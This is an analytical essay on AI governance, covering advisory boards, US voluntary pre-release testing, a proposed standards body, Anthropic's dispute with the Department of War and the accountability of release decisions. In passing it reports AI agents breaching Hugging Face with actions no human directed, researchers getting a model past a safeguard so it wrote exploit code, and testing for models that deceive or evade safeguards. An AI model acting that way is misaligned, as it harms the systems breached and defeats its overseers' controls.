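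The plan was still on hold in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature had no launch date and that ChatGPT's existing limits on erotica still applied.

Council members had a more obvious influence on ChatGPT's parental controls. OpenAI consulted some of them about which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and says their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. The company had already decided to build the controls and wanted advice on how to build them well. With adult content, the members were advising OpenAI on whether to go ahead at all, a question it apparently considered settled.

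### Google's council and Axon's board

Two older cases show how little an advisory board can do when a company doesn't want its advice.

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council less than two weeks after announcing it, before it could meet or give advice. Google had chosen the members without settling who ought to be represented, which was itself a question of values, and the members could not stop Google from dissolving the council.

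The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a better record. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on the cameras. In 2022 a majority of the board voted against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive responded by announcing a plan to put such drones in schools. The company paused the project within days, but nine members of the board resigned.

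After the board rejected a narrow plan, Axon announced a much broader one over members' objections. The board was only advisory, so it could not stop the announcement. The members' strongest option was to resign publicly, which they could do only once. The resignations may have helped keep the project paused, but they also left Axon with fewer independent advisers for its next decision.

### American testing before release

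A government has more authority than a company's own advisers, but pre-release testing in the United States has also been voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its aims include working with private companies to secure information systems and develop advanced AI, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

Under the order, developers can give the government early access to their most advanced models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes this as access up to 30 days before release, while MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it as access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The difference matters when a company gives a model to selected partners first, as Anthropic did with Claude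 Mythos Preview. Government testers would see such a model before the partners under MeriTalk's description, but might see it afterwards under CBS News'. In both descriptions 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer much less.

The order expressly forbids using the framework to require a licence or permit for new models. Government testers who find something alarming can warn the developer, but the order gives them no power to delay a release.

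The White House finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it dealt with models' hacking abilities and came weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. In September the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the AI companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. The Center for Democracy & Technology wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

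Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could give attackers ideas and developers might train their models to do well on it. That would justify withholding the test questions, but it's harder to see why the public shouldn't know which abilities the government worries about or which companies took part. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called for verifiable evidence rather than trust in institutions.

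Several things have changed since September, but none has yet made testing compulsory. On 29 September six technology companies signed a White House accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, staff who check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the auditors by the end of the month, and that they aim to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027.

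These auditors will check whether a company's controls and detection systems work as intended. That is useful to know after the Hugging Face incident, but the controls and systems could pass even if the company should never have released the model. Anthropic's yearly compliance check has the same limitation.

In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and six other companies agreed to some independent testing by signing a declaration called the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how the commitments would be enforced.

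The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November, would go much further. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the models it covers before release, along with information about training, tests and plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could take another 30. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

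If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead. This would prevent officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency would let models through without a proper review. Gottheimer argues that private testers can't replace the agency because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

### The plan for a standards body

Hassabis published his plan in July 2026, about a month after American export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two models. He modelled the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. TechCentral reported that AI companies would pay for it and the American government would back it. Independent technical experts would make up most of its board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source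 community.

At first, developers would volunteer their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Business Standard reports that the body would update its tests every quarter. Hassabis wrote that once the tests had proved reliable, passing them could quickly become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States, wherever the model came from.

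The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussion. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that models needed outside testing, but wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe ones, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground aircraft.

If passing the tests became compulsory, the body would be setting a pass mark for everyone in the American market, but its technical experts would have no special authority on how much risk other people should accept. Hassabis wrote that questions about new economic models and human purpose need discussion across society. At a Buckingham Palace event on 4 December he said that deep questions about AI "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The level of cyberattack risk that the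 clinics should accept seems like one of those questions.

Critics' main objections concerned independence and enforcement. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, said that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. A voluntary scheme, he said, produces "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also feared that a process limited to the companies would solve their problems while letting governments appear to be acting. Hassabis expects companies to take part partly for prestige, since being tested would mark a developer as important. Prestige may persuade companies to join, but one whose model did badly would have less reason to care about it.

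TechCentral raised a different worry, that a body answerable to the US government could become a tool of whichever president is in office. It also noted that African countries would have no say in a body that could decide which models they received.

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the companies had first wanted federal oversight but by late September were planning an authority of their own. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the authority would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It doesn't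 appear to have opened by early December.

Leaving the government out eases worries about political interference but worsens those about company influence. It also weakens the comparison with Finra. American stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join Finra, which can fine them or bar them from the business, and a federal regulator oversees it. A purely company-led authority would have no such power unless its members granted it.

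Competition might help a little, since Google and OpenAI each have a reason to want strict tests for the other's models. But all three companies also benefit from a pass mark they can all meet, and people outside the companies who bear the risk have no obvious place in negotiating it. A company-led authority could still be useful if it published its results, including the failures, because outsiders could then compare developers on the same tests.

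### Does anyone end up making the decision?

Suppose an outside evaluator has tested the flaw-finding model. When the clinics complain about its release, the company points to those tests. The clinics then ask the evaluator, which says that it measured the model's hacking ability and left the release decision to the company. Both replies are accurate, but the clinics still don't know who decided that they should bear the risk, a problem that might be called circular referral.

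Britain's institute doesn't certify models as safe, and American officials reviewing a model under the June order can't approve or refuse its release. Developers nevertheless mention these reviews in public. Altman told Axios in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for the American review, and called the process "productive". A reader could easily take that to mean the government was satisfied, and no result had been published to check it against.

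But Altman didn't say that the government had cleared Astra. OpenAI announced as its own finding that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. It also wrote, in both of its 2025 posts about the expert council, that it would remain responsible for its decisions. It could hardly have used the council to avoid responsibility for its decision on adult content, since it planned to overrule the council. The circle would be complete only if a developer claimed that someone else had made the decision, and OpenAI said its decisions were its own.

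The charge is mostly wrong about who formally decides, at least in OpenAI's case, but it is more persuasive about the impression that outside testing gives. People who hear that a government has examined a model may assume it considered whether the release was a good idea, when the testers may have looked only at the model's ability to hack. A developer could avoid this misunderstanding by stating, whenever it cites an outside review, what it asked the reviewers and who at the company decided the rest.

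### What advice can do without a veto

Advisers who can't block a release can still improve it. They may know things the company doesn't, as the clinicians did when OpenAI was working out how to alert parents. They can also attest that the company was warned. After the January 2026 meeting, OpenAI could no longer claim that nobody had warned it about erotica and emotional dependency. If it had launched the feature and a teenager had come to harm, journalists and lawyers would have asked about that meeting.

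A veto would create other problems. Developers might send fewer questions to a body that had one, or appoint members who would rarely use it. Voluntary testers might lose their access to models. A group of psychologists picked by OpenAI is also no more the elected moral police of the world than OpenAI is, and it isn't obvious that they should have the last word on what adults may read.

An outside body's advice is much less useful if the public doesn't hear it. The public learned of the council's warning from a newspaper, and may never learn what American testers thought of Astra. A company that wants advice without giving up the decision could agree in advance to publish the advice and its reply before launch. Under such an agreement, OpenAI would have had to explain why it thought adults' freedom was worth the risks its council had described, and it might have had a good explanation.

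## Should government rather than the developer settle contested uses?

A developer that consults outside advisers and testers still makes the release decision itself. It could instead leave contested questions to the government, selling its model for any purpose the law allows and withdrawing it when officials object. Two disputes between Anthropic and the Trump administration in 2026 show what that might involve. In one, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of its model Claude. In the other, the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to models that Anthropic had just released.

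### The case for letting government decide

Nobody elected the people who run AI companies. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, Hatheway objected that, however responsible the decision looked, the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives. People at the clinics in the earlier example can help vote out a president but not a chief executive.

People disagree sincerely about war, surveillance and risk, but they still need a common policy. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that voting is a respectful way to settle such disagreements because it gives each person's view equal weight. A company that settles them in its terms of service gives extra weight to the views of the people who run it. Those people may have excellent values, but people who disagree with them also believe their own values are excellent.

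This argument supports laws more than it supports officials' decisions, because Waldron was defending legislatures, where representatives of rival views argue before they vote. It would support a statute on autonomous weapons much more strongly than a clause that a department writes into its contracts, although voters can still punish the president who allowed the clause.

Joseph Raz gave a different test of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Roughly, an authority is legitimate over someone if she would do better at what she already has reason to do by following its orders than by relying on her own judgement. On this view, a government can have authority over a company on one question but not another. A government with good intelligence about foreign hackers might pass the test when it tells a developer to hold back a model. It is less likely to pass when the question is whether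 the model works reliably, because the developer may know more about that.

### Where legality falls short

Some things are lawful only because legislators haven't dealt with them yet. OpenAI probably broke no law when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it later decided the release was a mistake. Developers would have had little need for safety frameworks if obeying the law were enough.

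Laws also depend on what was practical when legislators wrote them. Suppose the law lets police read anything people post in public. This permission has little effect if officers have to read each post themselves. But if a model can read every post, the police could compile a file on every resident without any change in the law, even though nobody voted to allow that.

Officials may also have an interest in the outcome. Neither a department that wants a tool nor a company that wants to sell it is an impartial judge of whether the department should have it.

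Finally, a supplier may not want to take part. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to the work, but if he refuses, a keener chemist will do it. Williams thought that merely comparing outcomes leaves out George's special responsibility for what he does. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly join in a collective wrong share responsibility for it even if their own contribution makes no difference. A developer may therefore have reason to refuse to supply a model even if another company would supply one.

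A company differs somewhat from George because its staff may disagree with each other and it may describe a commercial decision as a moral one. But the people who build a model can still reasonably care what it does.

### The two limits Anthropic wanted to keep

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the military dispute. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but neither side contested most of the facts she set out.

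American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work were looser than its ordinary terms, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a weapon attack people without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

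In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

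Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on autonomous warfare mainly by arguing that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to do the job safely, given how grave a mistake would be. A later model might be reliable enough, and the department could test whether it was. On surveillance, he was partly worried that Claude would collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better tests won't settle how much surveillance a democracy should permit.

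On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplying national defence, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

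Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

### What happened after Anthropic refused

The government did much more than stop buying Claude.

| Measure in 2026 | What it did | Result in court |
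|---|---|---|
| President Trump's post, 27 February | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for some to phase it out | Lin found unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Barred the military's contractors and suppliers from any commercial activity with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban, and Lin ruled it unlawful |
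| Designation under a 2010 procurement law, 3 March | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for sensitive military systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law, 3 March | Kept Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' work for it | An appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Negotiations continued anyway. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, wrote in a memo that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

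OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its exact terms are unclear. Hegseth's January order applied to all contracts for AI services, so OpenAI presumably accepted a clause allowing any lawful use. Lin's ruling refers to a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on. Amodei called it "safety theater" in what The Information published as an internal memo.

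Amodei was not an impartial judge of a rival's contract. Whether he was right depends largely on whether OpenAI's safeguards can stop a lawful use. If they can't, OpenAI left both contested questions to the department.

### Why the courts reached different results

The 2010 law deals with the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin concluded in August that the law covers secret attacks and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

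Lin also found little evidence of danger. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude mid-operation, but the company had no access to the models once the department was using them. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing. Only the department's distrust was specific to Anthropic, and she attributed that mainly to the company's public criticism of the department. She ruled that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated its right to free speech.

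The way the department assessed the risk supports the worry about officials with a stake in the decision. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to write the assessment, but Michael, whose job was research and engineering, wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. He said a reorganisation had given his office this responsibility, but nobody had amended the regulations. The record also contained no discussion of less drastic measures, which the 2010 law required the department to consider.

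The 2018 law gave the government a better argument. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under that law by two votes to one on 25 September. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) explains that the law applies to "any person" and covers technology that someone may manipulate in a way that disrupts how it works. The majority reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. They accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but thought its motive was irrelevant.

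According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a violation of its terms. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during fighting, and the judges found this fear reasonable.

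Lin had given similar incidents less weight. The refusals she considered happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had promptly worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei then assured the department that the company did not object.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

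On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

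The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling limits what the government can do to the rest of Anthropic's business.

### The best case for each side

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. It argued that decisions about the conduct of war belong with officials who answer to the president and the American people. It also argued that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

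Michael gave the example of a meeting in December 2025 where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an attack can't wait for a software company to respond. Even without exceptions, somebody has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and if the contract leaves this vague, the two sides may end up arguing about it during an emergency. If every supplier had its own list of limits, the department would have to keep track of all of them.

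Anthropic's best reply is that it was restricting its own product, not the military. The department could use another system for the two prohibited purposes, and Hegseth said it had plenty of suppliers. Anthropic stated its limits openly, the department had worked under them for some time, and the company offered to leave. Officers who know in advance that Claude isn't available for a task can plan around that. A contract could also have settled the exceptions beforehand.

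This reply would be weaker if fewer companies could do the work. If only three developers had good enough models and all three refused, they would together have something close to the veto Hegseth complained about. That doesn't seem to have been the situation in February, when OpenAI was ready to sign.

The department therefore had a good reason to change suppliers, and Lin agreed that it was free to do so. It also had a plausible reason to keep Claude out of contractors' military work, because a model that refuses a task can fail a soldier no matter who bought it. But forbidding a contractor to use Claude in its unrelated civilian business did nothing to make weapons more reliable, and the argument for democratic control of the military doesn't justify it.

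### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, days after their launch. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the directive required an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*.

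The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic switched them off worldwide, presumably because it couldn't quickly separate American users from everyone else.

The government relied on export controls, which TechCentral described as built for physical goods and stretched to cover a cloud service. Ten days earlier, President Trump's order on voluntary testing had ruled out using the testing scheme to license new models. The Commerce Department was using a separate power, so it didn't necessarily violate the order. But the effect on a developer was much like a licence requirement imposed after launch.

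The government published little about its reasons. The trouble seems to have started when Amazon researchers got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they asked the model to read a program's code and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

*Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had never explained the controls. The day before, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written to Anthropic that his officials had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Diversion usually means that a product reaches someone who isn't supposed to have it. The phrase doesn't show who that might have been or what had changed since 12 June.

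Access returned in stages:

- On 26 June Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reported.
- On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to its users around the world. Mythos 5 came back only for a vetted group of American organisations.

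Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Anthropic said the negotiation had followed no rules, protocol or playbook.

The government may have had a good reason to act. If a safeguard fails on a model that finds flaws in software, a few days' delay could matter, and officials may know things about attackers that they can't publish. The suspension was also easy to reverse. But voters can't judge officials' reasons without knowing at least roughly what they are, so secrecy weakens the democratic argument for letting officials decide.

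The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company that became inconvenient. There is no public evidence that the suspension was retaliation for the military dispute, but an unexplained order against a company the government was already fighting in court was bound to raise that suspicion. A law with published grounds for a suspension, a time limit and a right of appeal would let officials act just as fast and give outsiders a way to check them.

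### Forbidding, compelling and permitting

People who want the government to decide could mean that it may forbid a release, that it may compel a company to supply its model, or that a developer may treat a use as acceptable because it is legal. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

A developer can consistently want the government to be able to stop a model and refuse to provide one for every lawful purpose. Amodei, for example, wants a federal agency able to block unsafe models. In a reply to his critic Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reprinted in full, he listed both his June call for that power and the February refusal among the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. Calvin had complained that a bill Anthropic drafted would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a release. If he is right, the company's support for such a power is weaker than it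 sounds.

A ban protects people a release might harm, and a company can obey it by doing nothing. An order to supply, however, makes the company's staff take part in something they may think is wrong. A city can close an unsafe restaurant, but that doesn't give it the right to make the chef cook. In Williams's example, a government could close the weapons laboratory without wronging George, but it would need a much stronger reason to make him work there.

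Forcing a company to sell may be justified if the country is under attack and only that company makes something it needs to defend itself. But this justification requires an urgent need and the lack of a willing alternative, while a ban on a dangerous product can be justified without either. By Hegseth's own account, the department had alternatives in February.

A government's silence about a release is not approval, even when it has the power to forbid the release. Officials may not have looked at the model, or may lack the legal power to act on what they found. Anthropic could lawfully offer Fable 5 to foreign customers on 11 June, needed a licence to do so by the next evening, and could do so without one again by 1 July. If it had judged the model only by its legal status, it would have had to reverse its judgment twice in three weeks without knowing why.

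Legality would be a better guide if an agency examined each model against published standards and could refuse to clear it. A developer could then reasonably give weight to the agency's clearance on the risks it had examined. But if the agency had examined only hacking and weapons, its clearance wouldn't help the developer decide whether to let a police force use the model to compile a file on every resident.

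## Who answers for a decision when the procedure was followed?

When a company follows its own procedure and people still get hurt, a court or regulator may be able to hold the company responsible. It is often harder to identify a person inside the company who should answer for the decision. The tester ran the tests, the manager collected the sign-offs, and the executive relied on both. Whether any of them is to blame depends on what each could have known and changed.

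### A release in which everyone did their job

Suppose the company in the earlier example offers its flaw-finding model to everyone, with blocks on harmful requests. During a trial, people who maintain old software complain that the blocks keep stopping their requests, so an engineer loosens the blocks for programs more than ten years old. The model passes every item on the checklist and goes on sale. Over the next two months, criminals use it to break into 40 small clinics that keep patient records in the same old program. Some clinics have to cancel a week of appointments.

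Nobody at the company broke a rule.

| Person | What they did | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Measured the model's hacking ability on the 50 programs on her list | That all 50 were new programs with staff to repair them | Her report, and perhaps the next list |
| Outside evaluator | Tested the model and its blocks a month before launch | Nothing about later changes to the blocks | The evaluator's own report |
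| Engineer | Loosened the blocks to help honest users | That criminals would get the same help | How strict the blocks were |
| Product manager | Checked that every sign-off was there | That the blocks had changed since the outside test | The launch date |
| Safety committee | Read a summary and recommended release | Who would suffer if the blocks failed, if it had asked | Its recommendation |
| Chief executive | Accepted the remaining risk | Whatever she asked her staff to find out | Almost anything |

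The engineer probably knew the most about the danger, and the chief executive had the most power to prevent it. A ten-minute conversation between the engineer and the tester might have been enough, but no item on the checklist required them to talk. The engineer assumed that the tester's tests covered old software, and she didn't know that he had changed the blocks.

The engineer's change let the criminals in, but he was solving a real problem for people trying to protect old systems. He had no reason to think he was the last person who would consider the clinics. The product manager had a better chance of catching the mistake, since her records showed that the blocks had changed after the outside test. She thought her job was to check that the sign-offs existed, which is what the company had told her.

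### Many hands, blamed computers and missing people

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He rejected two common solutions. One is to hold whoever is at the top responsible for everything, which can become a ritual where a leader "takes full responsibility" and suffers nothing. The other is to hold the organisation as a whole responsible, so no individual has to explain anything.

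Thompson preferred to consider each person separately. He asked whether the person's action, or failure to act, contributed to the result and, if so, whether she had a good excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. He thought officials lean too heavily on some excuses, including the claim that someone else would have done the same.

On this approach, the outside evaluator has a good excuse, because nobody could expect her to know about a change the company made after her test. The chief executive can also say she didn't know, but she decides what information reaches her and what the checklist covers, so her excuse is weaker than the engineer's, even though he was closer to the harm.

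Helen Nissenbaum took up Thompson's idea in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three barriers to accountability that she thought were common in computing. People treat bugs as inevitable, so nobody has to answer for them. People also blame the computer. Finally, companies keep the ownership and profits of software but use licence terms to disclaim liability for what it does. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Several people and organisations contributed to the accidents through faulty software, poor safety engineering and slow responses to complaints.

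Blaming the computer is even more tempting when it acts by itself. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company described them as able to take "dangerous actions that no human directed". California later sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both descriptions could be true, since people decided where to test the agents and how closely to watch them, even if nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

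In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the book that introduced the idea of accountability sinks, Dan Davies describes what happened to 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Schiphol Airport in 1999 without the right import papers. Airport staff couldn't forward them to Athens or send them back to Beijing, and the government had ordered them destroyed, so the staff put them in an industrial shredder. The airline later said the employees had been formally correct to obey but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies finds this unrealistic, because people who follow orders 99 times out of 100 are unlikely to recognise the one order they should refuse.

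An accountability sink breaks the connection between the people a decision affects and anyone able to change it. In another of Davies's examples, an airline passenger who has lost her seat complains to a gate attendant who has no power to give it back. An accountability sink can involve as few as two people. In *Accountability Sinks*, the blogger 250bpm describes a couple who take weekly turns washing the dishes. When one falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other doesn't feel responsible because it isn't their turn.

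An investigator could make progress on Thompson's problem by interviewing everyone involved, but that might do nothing about an accountability sink. She might learn that whoever wrote the company's checklist left three years ago, while the clinics are still phoning a support worker who can only tell them that the model passed its review. Davies's account therefore suggests asking whether a complaint can reach someone with the power to change the procedure. Nissenbaum's account would lead the clinics to ask who profits from the model and why that company doesn't pay for the damage.

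Sometimes the blame goes to a person who had too little power to prevent the failure. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, imagine a therapist who oversees several chatbots at once and has to step in when one of them gives an answer that is on a list of red flags. She is responsible if something goes wrong, but she can't follow every conversation closely enough to stop it. A company that gave her this job could truthfully say that a qualified human was in charge.

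### Experiments on passing a decision to someone else

Laboratory experiments suggest that people can reduce the blame they get by delegating, and that some of them delegate for this reason.

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put people into groups of four and gave each group 20 points, which were worth money. Player A could split the points equally, five each, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one each for the other two. A could also let B choose. Afterwards, one of the other two players could pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

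Most of the punishment for the unfair split went to whoever chose it. This held when A delegated the choice to B, even though A gained just as much and had picked someone with every reason to be selfish. A was also much more likely to delegate when the others could punish.

This is good evidence that delegation can shift blame, at least when people can see who did what. The clinics wouldn't see who made the decision inside the AI company, so they would probably blame the company as a whole. The experiment may be more relevant to blame inside the company. An executive who lets a safety committee decide could escape much of the criticism from her board, even if she chose the committee's members. But the players were strangers dealing with small sums, while a board knows its executives and can question them for months.

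In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber describe three experiments in which some participants repeatedly decided how much of a sum of money to share with a recipient, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants didn't have to tell agents to share less, because agents wanted to be hired and participants could switch to an agent who kept more of the money for them.

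Something similar could happen with outside testers whom developers choose and pay. If two firms offer to assess the flaw-finding model and one is a little more lenient, that firm may get more work even if nobody asks it to be lenient. But a testing firm has a reputation to protect and may publish its results, which gives it a reason to be strict that the agents in the laboratory didn't have. The comparison fits the company's own staff less well, because the chief executive doesn't hire a new safety committee for each release.

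A third experiment complicates the case for making people more accountable. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger asked people to act as regulators deciding whether to allow a drug that would help many patients but harm some (*Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, 1994). The drug was already on the market for some participants and new for others. Some participants expected to have to justify their decision.

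Participants accepted less risk from the new drug than from the existing one, and the difference was larger among those who expected to justify themselves. Those participants were also especially likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else when approving the new drug would create victims. More scrutiny of a decision may therefore lead to more referral, which the scrutiny was partly meant to prevent.

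The result probably carries over better to government reviewers than to developers. Like the participants, a reviewer gets more criticism for people harmed by something she approved than for people who would have benefited from something she delayed. An AI company loses sales while it waits, so it has a strong reason to decide. The effect also depends on what happens when nobody decides. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, if a government reviewer hesitated past the deadline, the developer could go ahead.

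None of these experiments involved an AI company or a written checklist. They show that people sometimes have a motive to pass a decision on and that doing so can work, but they can't show how often companies write procedures for that reason.

### How a written procedure can help outsiders

The clinics might be worse off without a written procedure. The engineer could have loosened the blocks after a chat in the corridor, and six months later nobody would remember whose idea it was. With a change log and dated sign-offs, an investigator can see that the blocks changed after the outside test and that the product manager approved the launch a week later. The investigator could then ask the manager why she didn't order another test.

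A sign-off is most useful when it comes from a named person who had the power to refuse. Anthropic's Risk Reports have this advantage, because outsiders know which two executives to question if a report turns out to be badly wrong. OpenAI's posts about GPT-6 Astra use "we", which is much less helpful.

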